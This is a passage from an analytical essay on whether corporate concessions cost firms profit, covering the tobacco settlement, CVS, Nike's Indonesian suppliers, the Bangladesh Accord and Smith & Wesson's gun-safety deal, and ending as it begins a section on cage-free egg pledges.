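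Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They gave up billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters, branded merchandise and paid placement in films, and promised not to target young people. The agreement also dissolved three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies, including the successor to the committee that the Frank Statement had announced. In return the states dropped their lawsuits.

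The settlement was binding and costly, but it was much easier for the companies to accept than it looks. Each company's payments rose and fell with the number of cigarettes it sold, so they worked like a tax. The large manufacturers all raised their prices together, by 45 cents a pack right after signing, and smokers paid most of the cost. Small companies that stayed out of the settlement could have undercut them, so the states passed laws requiring those companies to pay money into escrow for each cigarette they sold. As with the ban on CFCs, everyone's costs went up at once. The manufacturers kept their business and removed a threat that might have destroyed it, so the settlement was a large concession but probably not a sacrifice of profit.

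They also worked around it. The industry more than doubled its marketing spending between 1998 and 2003, and most of the money went into discounts on cigarettes in shops.

### What reduced smoking

About 43 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 18 percent around 2014, according to a message from the health official Howard Koh quoted in *Additional comments to OEHHA*. By 2022 the figure was below 12 percent.

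We can't credit the settlement with most of that decline. Adult smoking had already fallen to about 24 percent by 1998. The rate fell by roughly 1.8 percent of its level each year between 1965 and 1998, and at almost exactly the same pace between 1998 and 2014. The settlement may still have had an effect, since the decline might otherwise have slowed, but there is no visible break in the adult figures.

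The effect of price is easier to see. Economists generally find that when cigarette prices rise by 10 percent, people buy about 4 percent fewer cigarettes. The 45-cent rise increased a price of around $2 by a little over 20 percent, which should have cut sales by 8 or 9 percent. Consumption fell by about 7 or 8 percent between 1998 and 2000. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, but its size suggests that the settlement worked early on mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. Taxes raise prices more directly, and Congress increased the federal tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in 2009.

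Smoking fell more among teenagers, who have less money. About 36 percent of high-school students smoked in 1997 and 22 percent in 2003. Higher prices, the new marketing limits and an advertising campaign funded by the settlement all arrived in those years, so their effects are hard to separate.

Smoking bans also help, and like the other measures, they did not require the manufacturers to change their minds. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 workplace studies in 2002 and found that making a workplace entirely smoke-free was associated with a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the share of staff who smoked. Those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day.

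The racketeering case cost the companies less than its findings might suggest. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the government couldn't use racketeering law to take away past profits, and Kessler refused the government's request for $14 billion in remedies. One financial analyst called the outcome a complete win "from a business perspective", according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. Kessler did order the companies to publish corrections. They fought the version for shop counters for 16 years, and nearly 200,000 shops displayed the signs from October 2023 to June 2025, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc. et al*.

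### CVS stops selling

On 5 February 2014, CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its shops, which numbered more than 7,600, by October. It stopped a month early. Pharmacists' organisations had long objected to selling cigarettes beside medicines, and San Francisco and Boston had already banned pharmacies from selling them, but no boycott or national law forced the company to act.

CVS expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue, including tobacco customers' other purchases. That was about 1.6 percent of its 2013 revenue of nearly $127 billion. It expected a proportionally larger loss in profit of 17 cents a share in a full year, or about 4 percent of earnings.

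CVS's chief executive, Larry Merlo, said that selling tobacco was inconsistent with the company's purpose. He also had a commercial reason to stop, because CVS wanted to become a health-care company. It ran walk-in clinics, managed drug benefits for employers and insurers, and was seeking partnerships with hospitals, and it was awkward to offer help with chronic disease in shops that sold cigarettes. On the day it stopped selling tobacco, it renamed itself CVS Health. Weeks later it began offering employers a drug plan that put rivals still selling tobacco at a disadvantage by charging patients up to $15 more per prescription at their pharmacies.

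CVS's own announcement supports the view that it stopped selling tobacco simply as an investment in its reputation. The company told investors that it had found other opportunities to offset the lost profit, and it left its earnings forecast and five-year projections unchanged. On those figures, it was not sacrificing profit. Total revenue kept growing afterwards, but mostly from prescriptions and drug benefits, so the growth is weak evidence of whether the investment paid off.

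But Walgreens, CVS's closest rival, also had clinics and health-care ambitions and went on selling cigarettes, so the commercial case for stopping can't have been obvious. CVS's managers may have cared enough about smoking to choose the healthier option when the financial case was close. Modest convictions could be enough with only 4 percent of earnings at stake, whereas managers at Philip Morris would have needed convictions strong enough to give up the entire business.

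The effect on smokers was real but limited. In a 2017 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Jennifer Polinski and colleagues compared household cigarette purchases before and after CVS stopped selling them. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely to stop buying them than households that had bought elsewhere, which is surprisingly large given that another shop was usually close by. But CVS funded the study and employed several of the researchers, and a household that stops recording purchases hasn't necessarily stopped smoking. CVS had earlier estimated that total cigarette sales fell by about 1 percent in 13 states where it had a large share of the pharmacy market.

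### The "smoke-free" promises

The manufacturers now sell alternatives to cigarettes. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, said in 2016 that it wanted to replace cigarettes with products that don't burn tobacco. The main ones are IQOS, a device that heats tobacco, and Zyn nicotine pouches. These brought in a little over 40 percent of its revenue in 2025, and it aims for more than two-thirds by 2030. British American Tobacco wants half its revenue to come from smokeless products by 2035 and had reached about 18 percent in 2025.

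Critics doubt that this is a departure from the old strategy. Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, count the promotion of electronic products as "harm reduction" among the industry's seven main tactics. Truth Initiative, in *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science*, objects that companies are again sponsoring journal issues and presenting their research at scientific conferences. (Truth Initiative is itself a product of the 1998 settlement, which paid for its creation.)

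The companies have a better case than in 1954. Smokers who switch completely avoid most of the toxic products of burning, and cigarette sales in Japan have roughly halved since the mid-2010s, as heated tobacco spread. But Philip Morris International still sold about 617 billion cigarettes in 2024, only about 2 percent fewer than in 2020. Its targets are for the new products' share of revenue, which can rise without any fall in cigarette sales. Unlike DuPont, tobacco companies can profitably sell the substitute alongside the old product, and they have set no worldwide date to stop selling cigarettes.

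## Wages in Indonesian shoe factories and safety in Bangladeshi clothing factories

Unlike Philip Morris, which made its own cigarettes, Nike made hardly any of its own shoes. It designed and advertised them, and contractors in Indonesia and elsewhere in Asia ran the factories. Most clothing brands also use contractors. A brand that gives in to a campaign over factory wages or safety may therefore be able to pass the cost on to its suppliers, so the campaign can win a real concession without costing the brand much.

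### Nike's contractors in Indonesia

Jeff Ballinger, an American labour activist, spent several years around 1990 studying the Indonesian factories that supplied Nike. *Harper's* published his short article about them in 1992, CBS broadcast a report in 1993, and newspapers and other magazines then covered the story. Activists wanted the contractors to pay at least the legal minimum wage and to treat workers better. The consumer boycotts they organised against Nike, Reebok, Adidas and Gap spread to hundreds of American campuses.

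Nike adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992, but no outsider could enforce it. In 1998 its chairman, Phil Knight, admitted that Nike's products had "become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised a higher minimum age for workers and cleaner air in the factories. He did not promise a general pay rise, but wages in many of the factories had already gone up.

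In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), the economists Harrison and Scorse tested whether the campaigns contributed to that. They used the Indonesian government's annual survey of manufacturers, which firms must answer by law. It covered about 13,000 firms in 1990 and more than 18,000 by 1999.

Indonesia's minimum wage doubled in real terms during the same years, so anyone who simply compared wages before and after the campaigns would have credited the activists with the effect of the law. The United States had threatened to withdraw tariff privileges over violations of labour rights, and the Indonesian government responded mainly by raising the minimum. However, as Harrison and Scorse (2004) explained in an early version of their paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, the minimum wage applied to all manufacturers, while the activists concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing.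 Factories in other industries therefore show roughly how the law and the export boom affected wages without a campaign.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Harrison and Scorse's *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005), a version of the study written for managers, gives figures that illustrate it. In exporting factories that made textiles, shoes or clothes, production workers' average annual pay rose from $623 in 1990 to $886 in 1996, an increase of $263 in 1996 dollars. In other exporting factories, it rose from $824 to $905, an increase of $81. If pay in the first group would also have risen by $81 without the campaigns, the campaigns added $182 a year.

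That assumption is doubtful. Shoe and clothing factories started with lower wages, so a rising minimum wage would have forced them to raise pay by more than other factories even without activists. Harrison and Scorse therefore made a narrower comparison. They identified the districts where the press and campaigners had focused on suppliers to brands such as Nike, Reebok and Adidas, and compared foreign-owned and exporting factories there with their counterparts in the same three industries elsewhere, controlling for other influences on pay. Real wages for unskilled workers rose by an extra 20 to 25 percent in the targeted districts between 1990 and 1996.

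Two other results make it more plausible that the campaigns caused this. Skilled workers at the targeted factories got no extra rise, as expected if the pressure was about the lowest paid. And in the same industries, factories that were neither foreign-owned nor exporters raised wages by less than similar factories in the rest of manufacturing. Harrison and Scorse also classified each factory by its industry, ownership and exports at the start of the period, so factories that later began exporting couldn't distort the comparison. Some other change confined to shoe and clothing exporters in those districts could still have caused the same pattern, but I don't know of an obvious candidate.

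The minimum wage alone raised unskilled workers' pay by about 25 percent in real terms, according to the 2004 version. The minimum wage and the campaigns together raised their pay by as much as 50 percent at the targeted factories.

### Jobs and profits in the targeted factories

Many economists expected campaigns like this to hurt the people they were meant to help, because factories may hire fewer workers or move abroad if labour costs more. The *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof argued that poor countries needed more sweatshops because the alternatives were worse.

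The 2010 paper found some of the harms this argument predicts. Investment and profits fell at the targeted firms, and smaller factories became more likely to close. But it found no significant effect on employment. In the 2004 version, growth at the surviving factories offset the jobs lost in closures. The average exporting factory in the three industries had 404 production workers in 1990 and 766 in 1996.

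The minimum wage did reduce unskilled employment across manufacturing, by as much as 10 percentage points according to Harrison and Scorse. One likely reason for the difference is that the activists had picked factories whose customers could afford to pay more. Nike sold shoes with large margins to a growing market, whereas the law also covered factories that made cheap goods for people with little money.

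This is good evidence that the campaign did not destroy jobs overall, though the workers whose factories closed may not have been the ones larger factories hired. The gains may also have been temporary. The study stops in 1996 because the 1997 currency crisis made it impossible to identify what caused later changes. Nike was already shifting production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia, and its code of conduct did not oblige it to keep buying from factories that had raised wages.

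### Rana Plaza and the agreement that followed

On 24 April 2013, an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing 1,134 people. It housed five clothing factories. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers told their workers to come in.

Brands had been paying for factory audits for years, and auditors had visited some of the factories in Rana Plaza without raising the alarm about the building. Unions and labour groups already had a different scheme, a 2012 draft agreement that provided for "binding and legally enforceable arbitration" between brands and unions (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights*, 2013). Only PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo had signed it before the collapse. At a meeting in Dhaka in 2011, representatives of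 Walmart and Gap had said it wasn't "financially feasible" for brands to pay for fire and electrical repairs in thousands of factories.

Within a month of the collapse, more than 40 companies had signed a stronger version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. H&M, Tesco and Benetton were among the first. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) counts 67 companies by early July, and the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* counts 220 by July 2015. Two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed as equal parties, along with Bangladeshi unions.

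The Accord was a binding agreement, and it worked as follows.

Brands had to disclose which factories supplied them, and engineers who answered to the Accord inspected those factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards. The Accord published the results, so a brand couldn't hide a bad report as it could with its own audits. Each factory got a list of repairs with deadlines, and engineers came back to check the work. If a factory had to close for repairs, its owner and the brands had to ensure that workers kept their income (Clean Clothes Campaign, *The Accord on Safety*).

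If a factory still refused to make the repairs after warnings, every brand that had signed the agreement had to stop buying from it. The owner therefore couldn't replace one signatory's orders with another's. The rule also prevented signatories from gaining an advantage over stricter rivals by continuing to use a cheaper, dangerous factory.

Brands also had to make the repairs affordable. Partners for Dignity and Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) lists the permitted methods: higher prices for the clothes, cheap loans or direct payments. Brands also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh, because otherwise they could have met their obligations by leaving.

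Disputes went to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could take the committee's decision to arbitration. According to the Retail Council of Canada (2018), the courts of the brand's home country could then enforce the award under the treaty that most countries use for international commercial arbitration. For example, a union that won an award against a German retailer over a fire door in a Dhaka factory could ask a German court to enforce it.

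### The North American alternative

*Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013) points out that Walmart and Gap were not among the early signatories. Gap feared lawsuits in the United States and said it was ready to sign if the other parties changed how the courts would resolve disputes. Since Gap was otherwise willing to accept inspections and repairs, its objection is some evidence that the enforcement clause had real force.

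In July 2013 Walmart, Gap, Target and other North American companies set up their own five-year programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories, published reports and cut off suppliers that didn't make repairs. Its members had obligations to the Alliance, including fees, but unions weren't parties to the agreement and couldn't take a member to arbitration over unfunded repairs. A company could leave early if it paid what it owed. The Alliance gave workers a telephone helpline, which received more than 233,000 calls in its first years, according to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*.

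Factories under the legally binding Accord and those under the Alliance completed similar shares of their repairs, by the programmes' own figures, which suggests that legal force was not decisive. A Bangladeshi manufacturer wrote in FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza* that the Accord had identified more than 122,000 safety violations by October 2018 and that factories had fixed around 90 percent of them. The Alliance reported 93 percent when it closed at the end of that year.

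The comparison is less damaging to the Accord than it looks. Several hundred factories supplied members of both programmes, so some of the Alliance's repairs were also the Accord's. In 2016 labour groups that supported the Accord examined shared factories and complained that the Alliance listed some as on track although they had missed deadlines for fixing serious hazards. The Alliance might also have been weaker, or not existed at all, if its members hadn't needed an answer to the Accord. Even so, the repair rates suggest that inspections, publicity and the threat of losing customers brought about much of the repair work in both programmes. The power to sue a brand probably mattered less to the average factory than supporters of that power hoped.

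### Two arbitrations

The unions used that power in 2016, when IndustriALL and UNI brought cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two global brands, whose names remained confidential. They said the brands had failed to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and had not helped to make the repairs affordable.

The brands argued that the tribunal shouldn't hear the cases, but in September 2017 it decided that it could. One brand settled that December, and the other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Of that, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 went to a union fund for supply chain workers.

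The $2.3 million was a small sum for a global brand, and no arbitrator ever ruled on how much a brand had to pay towards a supplier's repairs. But the unions obtained the money without a boycott or a new disaster in the news. By 2018 most shoppers had stopped thinking about Rana Plaza, so a promise that relied on their attention would have been weaker. Other signatories also learned that the unions were prepared to sue.

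### The Accord from 2018 to 2026

The original Accord ran for five years. Many brands signed a follow-up in 2018, but the Bangladeshi government and factory owners wanted the foreign programme to leave, and a court in Dhaka ordered its office to close. Under a compromise, the Accord handed its inspections in June 2020 to a new local body that brands, unions and factory owners govern together.

The unions objected that factory owners would now help to supervise their own inspections. They threatened to leave the new body unless the brands signed another enforceable agreement. The brands signed one in September 2021. The agreement, now called the International Accord, allowed for expansion to other countries, and a programme in Pakistan began in 2023.

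*300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026) reports that the Accord has more signatories than ever before. In Bangladesh it covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers at the end of August 2026, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. By then inspectors had recorded almost 294,000 safety findings, and average progress on repairs was 81 percent. That is lower than in 2018, but the number of findings has more than doubled since then, so factories haven't necessarily become less safe. Hundreds of them still have outstanding hazards.

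The Bangladeshi agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and the parties are preparing to negotiate its renewal. Once a binding agreement expires, a company can leave it as freely as Ford abandoned its fuel economy pledge. For example, FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that the two companies did not renew their membership this year. Campaigners say inspectors had found lockable gates at a supplier to each company.

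### Did safer factories cost jobs?

*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* gives the most worrying estimate: the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 percent fewer clothing factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer people working in the industry by 2017. These figures come from a method called synthetic control, which compares Bangladesh with a weighted average of other countries and treats that average as what would have happened without the disaster.

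I think the fall in the number of factories is at least partly real. The industry association's count dropped from nearly 5,900 to about 4,200 within a year of the collapse, and small subcontractors were the least able to pay for repairs. But the estimate covers the whole reaction to the disaster, not just the Accord and the Alliance. In December 2013 the government also raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77 percent. Harrison and Scorse could separate the effects of the minimum wage and activism in Indonesia because the minimum wage law applied to every industry. In Bangladesh the increase applied only to the industry that campaigners had targeted, so comparing countries can't separate the two effects.

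The estimated loss also includes jobs that the industry might have created but didn't. Bangladesh's clothing exports grew by about 30 percent in the four years after the collapse, so foreign buyers did not leave the country en masse. Jobs that were never created still matter to the people who would have taken them, but they are harder to measure than layoffs, and the estimate depends on how closely a combination of other countries resembles Bangladesh.

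Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many had ignored it. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 84 suppliers to members of the Alliance, which enforced the rule first at a randomly chosen group of them. Those factories complied more with the law and became slightly safer, with no detectable harm to employment, wages or productivity. But a committee is much cheaper than a sprinkler system or stronger columns, so the trial can't show that major repairs were harmless.

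Higher standards can also bring a factory more orders. Distelhorst and Locke, in *Does Compliance Pay?*, followed more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries and found that when a factory began complying with social standards, buyers increased their annual purchases from it by about 4 percent on average. The effect came mostly from clothing factories. An increase of that size would help pay for a modest improvement but not for rebuilding a factory.

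These results don't support the claim that campaigns for higher standards usually destroy jobs. Employment didn't fall substantially in Indonesia, where the evidence is best. The evidence from Bangladesh is consistent with a serious loss of jobs, but it doesn't show how much of that loss safety rules caused. Small factories were most at risk in both countries, and campaigners should probably expect some of them to close.

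### Who paid

Nike could easily have afforded the Indonesian wage rises. In 1998 it said that factory labour made up about 4 percent of the cost of a ninety-dollar shoe, or $3.60. A 25 percent rise would have added 90 cents if Nike had paid all of it, though falling profits at the targeted factories suggest that it did not. Harrison and Scorse report that Nike's share of the world footwear market rose by almost half during the 1990s, even as it spent money on supplier wages and on repairing its image.

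We can't know how much Nike would have sold if it had ignored the critics. But Nike depended on its brand and had good reason to spend a few cents a pair to protect it, and I see no sign that it sacrificed profit. Its contractors probably did end up poorer, but they had little choice because Nike was such a powerful customer.

In Bangladesh the brands' guaranteed contribution was also small. Their fees paid for inspections, training and administration, and no company had to pay more than $500,000 a year. H&M's revenue in 2013 was roughly $20 billion, about 40,000 times the maximum fee. Repairs cost far more. A 2016 study for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's finance arm estimated the cost for the country's export factories at roughly $900 million, and factory owners paid most of it.

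The duty to make repairs affordable was supposed to shift some of that cost to the brands. It was the part of the Accord most likely to cost them significant money, but also the vaguest, because it didn't set a price or a share. A brand could offer a loan, which the factory had to pay back, or promise better terms and then bargain as hard as ever over the next order. Mark Anner, a labour scholar at Penn State, calculated in 2018 that the prices foreign buyers paid Bangladeshi factories had fallen by about 13 percent since the collapse. If so, shops had little extra cost to pass on to consumers, and factory owners were paying for repairs out of a shrinking margin.

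The brands still made a large concession by signing. They accepted public inspections and a legal liability of unknown size, which almost all of them had refused a year earlier. But after 1,134 deaths, refusing had become riskier, because a brand that didn't sign could be publicly linked to the next collapse. Most signatories probably stood to lose less by joining the Accord than by taking that risk.

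## Smith and Wesson's agreement on gun safety

In March 2000 the gun maker Smith & Wesson signed an agreement on gun safety that no other manufacturer joined and that many of its own customers detested. Over the following year it lost more than a third of its sales. Smith & Wesson was in a weaker position than the clothing brands that joined the Bangladesh Accord, which signed alongside many of their rivals and probably had few customers who objected to safer factories.

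### Why the company wanted a deal

In October 1998 New Orleans became the first American city to sue gun makers, much as the states had sued tobacco companies, and dozens of others followed. The cities argued that manufacturers left out locks and other safety devices, and that careless marketing and distribution let guns reach criminals and children. They wanted the companies to pay for the police work and medical care that shootings required, and to change how they designed and sold guns.

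The cities had a difficult case, because the guns had usually worked as intended and somebody else had committed the crime. In February 1999 a jury in a similar private lawsuit cleared Smith & Wesson but found three other defendants liable. Losing to the cities and counties could cost Smith & Wesson far more than its sales of about $112 million a year. According to the company's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), an annual report to investors, one Michigan county demanded more than $400 million from each defendant.

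The federal government added to the pressure after the Columbine school shooting in April 1999. That December, Andrew Cuomo, who ran the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), said HUD might sue on behalf of the country's 3,191 public housing authorities. *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by Smoking Gun, a group critical of the gun industry, draws on Cuomo's memoir to describe the talks that followed. His staff telephoned five manufacturers, and only Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, agreed to talk. Shultz had previously run an office furniture company and was facing more than 30 lawsuits. He insisted on secrecy, so they met at airports. A lawyer from Glock, a rival gun maker, joined them in February but dropped out in early March.

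### What each side promised

According to HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, Smith & Wesson promised to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and to build a lock into every gun within two years. Within a year its handguns had to be hard for a child under six to fire. The company would also spend 2 percent of its firearms revenue on "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire, and put the technology into all new models within three years.

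The rules for dealers were more contentious. Dealers who wanted to keep selling Smith & Wesson guns had to wait for a completed background check before each sale, however long it took, and sell only to people who had passed a safety course or exam. They could not take part in gun shows unless every seller there ran background checks. A customer who bought several handguns could take only one home at first and had to wait two weeks to collect the others. Smith & Wesson had to act against dealers who broke the rules, and an oversight commission could make it stop supplying them. Manufacturers would choose only one of the commission's five members.

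In return, the governments that signed would drop their lawsuits against Smith & Wesson and not bring similar ones. The Treasury Department listed eleven cities and counties as the first to sign, including Los Angeles, Detroit and Miami-Dade. The states of New York and Connecticut also signed. The agreement was supposed to be enforceable as both a contract and a court order.

The agreement may have demanded less than it seemed to. In April, Smith & Wesson published its own interpretation, which described most of the terms as things it already did. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) called the settlement a sham for that reason. Both had a motive to play the agreement down, since the group wanted tougher gun control and the company wanted to calm its customers. But Smith & Wesson had been supplying child safety locks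 since 1997.

### The boycott

Shultz said at the signing that the company had realised its decision "would not be popular with everyone", according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson agrees to install locks in unprecedented deal*. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's most powerful gun-rights group, reacted within days. *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000), published by its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, accused the company of running up "the white flag of surrender" and pointed out that its owner, the conglomerate Tomkins, was British. The NRA also called for a boycott.

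Dealers also objected to the agreement because it barred them from selling large-capacity magazines and semi-automatic assault weapons, without making clear that the ban applied only to Smith & Wesson's products. A shop might therefore have had to give up other makers' goods to keep selling Smith & Wesson's. The trade journalist Robert Hausman counted about 22,000 retailers that stocked the company's guns. Smith & Wesson insisted that the rules covered only its own products, and Hausman later reported that a draft of the dealers' code confirmed this. He added that distributors had renewed their old contracts. Many people were therefore boycotting the company over rules that its dealers were not yet following.

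The boycott was easy to join because Ruger, Glock, Beretta and others sold comparable handguns. Customers could punish Smith & Wesson without giving up much, and dealers could drop the brand and still have guns to sell.

The other manufacturers stayed out. Glock briefly considered signing, partly because it feared losing police contracts, but refused on 21 March, four days after the announcement. The boycott could not have shown up in sales figures by then, although Glock could guess its effect. According to Cuomo, the gun makers also refused because they thought they would get immunity without conceding anything if George W. Bush won the presidency. Bush had done well in the primaries on 7 March, and his home state of Texas had already restricted lawsuits of this kind.

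### Sales, jobs and the price of the company

The best figures come from audited accounts that Saf-T-Hammer (2001), Smith & Wesson's next owner, filed with the securities regulator. The company's net sales fell 37 percent, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million in the year to April 2001. Gross profit, which is sales minus the cost of making the goods, fell from $30.8 million to $7.5 million.

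In June 2000 the company decided to halt nearly all production for July, and up to 400 of its 800 workers were expected to be laid off. Its president named the boycott as one reason for the halt, according to a CNSNews report, *Smith & Wesson President Admits Consumer Anger Hurting Sales* (2000), that survives as a copy on a gun owners' forum. In October, after Shultz had lost his job, the company laid off about 125 people. Both of its plants were still operating in 2002, although HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* reports that it also closed two factories.

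In May 2001 Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a tiny Arizona firm that made gun locks. Tomkins had paid $112.5 million for it in 1987, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. Saf-T-Hammer also received almost $29 million in cash and took on a $30 million debt to Tomkins. These roughly cancel out, so $15 million is a fair guide to the price of the business.

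### Was it the boycott?

A weak market is the first alternative to the usual explanation that the boycott ruined Smith & Wesson. American handgun production fell by 52 percent between 1993 and 1999, or about 11 or 12 percent a year, according to press figures that the company quoted to its investors. If the market kept shrinking at that rate, it would explain a little under a third of the company's lost sales. This may be an overestimate, because much of the industry's decline came from makers of cheap, small-calibre handguns stopping production, and Smith & Wesson never made cheap concealable guns.

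A boycott by American gun owners should also reduce sales more in the United States than abroad. Smith and Wesson's American sales did fall more, by about 42 percent compared with 8 percent abroad, but a jump in Latin American sales accounts for much of that difference. Sales to Europe and Asia fell by 30 percent, which the NRA is unlikely to have caused, so the company probably had other problems as well.

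The lawsuits can't explain much of the fall in sales, because rivals faced them too and customers had no reason to switch brands over them. They do help explain the price Tomkins got for the company, because it gave the buyer no protection against them. One London analyst said the liability was "reflected in the price". The Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001) blamed both the lawsuits and the boycott.

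Smith & Wesson was also a poor business before the agreement. Tomkins claimed in its sale announcement that the company made an operating profit of $13 million in the year to April 2000 (copied in The Auto Channel's *Tomkins Disposes of Smith & Wesson*, 2001). The audited accounts show $3.4 million, and a small net loss after interest and tax. Tomkins was selling everything outside engineering, so it might well have sold Smith & Wesson even without the agreement, though presumably for more.

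The boycott therefore probably caused most of the collapse in sales, and it was one of several reasons for the low price. But sales recovered to $76.5 million in the first year under the new owner, and in the nine months to January 2003 they were 31 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the figures Smith & Wesson first reported. Demand for guns rose across the industry after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The company also credited its return to American ownership, a friendlier government in Washington and a fading backlash.

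### How the agreement ended

The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, did not enforce the agreement. Smith & Wesson's new owner argued that it had never been legally binding, partly because the company had received nothing in return.

That argument had some force. In June 2000, HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000) said that 17 local governments had dropped their suits and that Philadelphia would be next. But two years later the company reported that nine of the cities and counties that signed had been suing it, and that none of the nine had permanently dismissed its case under the agreement. Philadelphia's case ended only when the courts threw it out. Boston settled separately with the company in December 2000, but both sides cancelled that settlement in 2002 when the city gave up its lawsuit.

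The Bangladesh Accord survived its first years partly because unions that wanted it enforced could go to arbitration. Smith & Wesson's agreement depended on a federal administration that left office ten months after the signing, and on cities that hadn't kept their side of the bargain. The company kept working on smart guns for a time, but the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid for most of that work. According to HuffPost, Smith & Wesson later broke its pledge that new models would not take magazines of more than ten rounds.

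Meanwhile, the legal threat to the whole industry was shrinking. Courts dismissed suits by Atlanta, Bridgeport and Miami-Dade against gun companies, and by 2002 about 28 states had passed laws against such cases. Some cities were still winning rulings, and in June 2002 Ohio's highest court revived most of Cincinnati's suit. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Exceptions include claims over defective guns and knowing violations of gun sales laws. The companies that had refused to sign the agreement got the same legal protection as Smith and Wesson, and they had not lost any customers by refusing.

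### Punished for conceding

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm that meets a demand gives up some profit but escapes the harm h that the activist threatened. Smith & Wesson's experience calls for another term. Let p be the punishment that a firm suffers from people who oppose the demand. The firm then concedes only if

π(x_D) + r − p ≥ π(x₀) − h.

For Nike, p was close to zero, because hardly anyone would stop buying its shoes over better wages in Indonesia. CVS lost its cigarette sales, but smokers had little reason to take their prescriptions elsewhere in protest. For Smith & Wesson, p was very large. If the boycott caused two thirds of the fall in gross profit, it cost the company about $15 million in one year, as much as Saf-T-Hammer paid to buy the whole company.

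The people who wanted the concession could also do little to reward it. In 2002, American police forces and other agencies bought only about 15 percent of the company's handguns, while American consumers bought about 65 percent. Mayors could praise the company, but they couldn't replace the customers it had lost. Most of the lawsuits also continued, so Smith & Wesson suffered p without escaping h.

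In March 2000 Shultz could reasonably think that a single defeat in court might bankrupt the company, that the cities would keep their word, and that at least Glock might follow him. On those assumptions, signing the agreement was a sensible way to protect the company, so the fact that it turned out badly doesn't make it a sacrifice of profit. He may have had other motives as well, since he said in 2021 that he didn't regret it.

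Smith & Wesson warned its investors that enforcement could badly damage its ability to compete, since no rival had accepted the same restrictions. AI companies raise a similar worry about slowing down alone. The negotiators had partly anticipated this problem and made some duties depend on other manufacturers. Smith & Wesson would have to extend smart-gun technology from new models to all new guns if the eight largest manufacturers agreed to do the same. It would also have to adopt stricter reforms if other makers accepted them and the group accounted for half of American handgun sales. But its basic duties applied from the start, even if no one else joined. Collective commitments such as the Amazon soy moratorium try to bind most of an industry at once. If the basic duties had similarly waited until makers with half the market signed, angry customers would have had fewer alternatives. The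 agreement might then never have taken effect, but Smith & Wesson would have risked much less by offering to sign.

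## Company pledges on eggs from caged hens

In September 2015 McDonald's promised to stop using eggs from caged hens in its American and Canadian restaurants within ten years. Smith & Wesson had angered its customers and its rivals had not joined it, but hardly any McDonald's customers objected, and over the next seven months Taco Bell, Subway, Wendy's, Target, Kroger and Walmart made similar promises. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that more than 2,700 companies worldwide had done so by mid-2025. By then, many of the biggest were about to miss their deadlines.

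Most egg-laying hens live in battery cages, which farmers stack in rows inside a barn. Each hen gets less than half a square foot and can't spread her wings. Cage-free hens usually live indoors too, but they can walk around, perch and nest.

### How campaigners won the pledges

In the early 2000s, American animal-welfare groups shifted their pressure from egg farms to the companies that buy eggs. Three natural-food grocers, including Whole Foods, made the first comprehensive pledges in 2005 (Mendez and Peacock, 2023, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*). These pledges were easy to win because the grocers probably already had cage-free suppliers.

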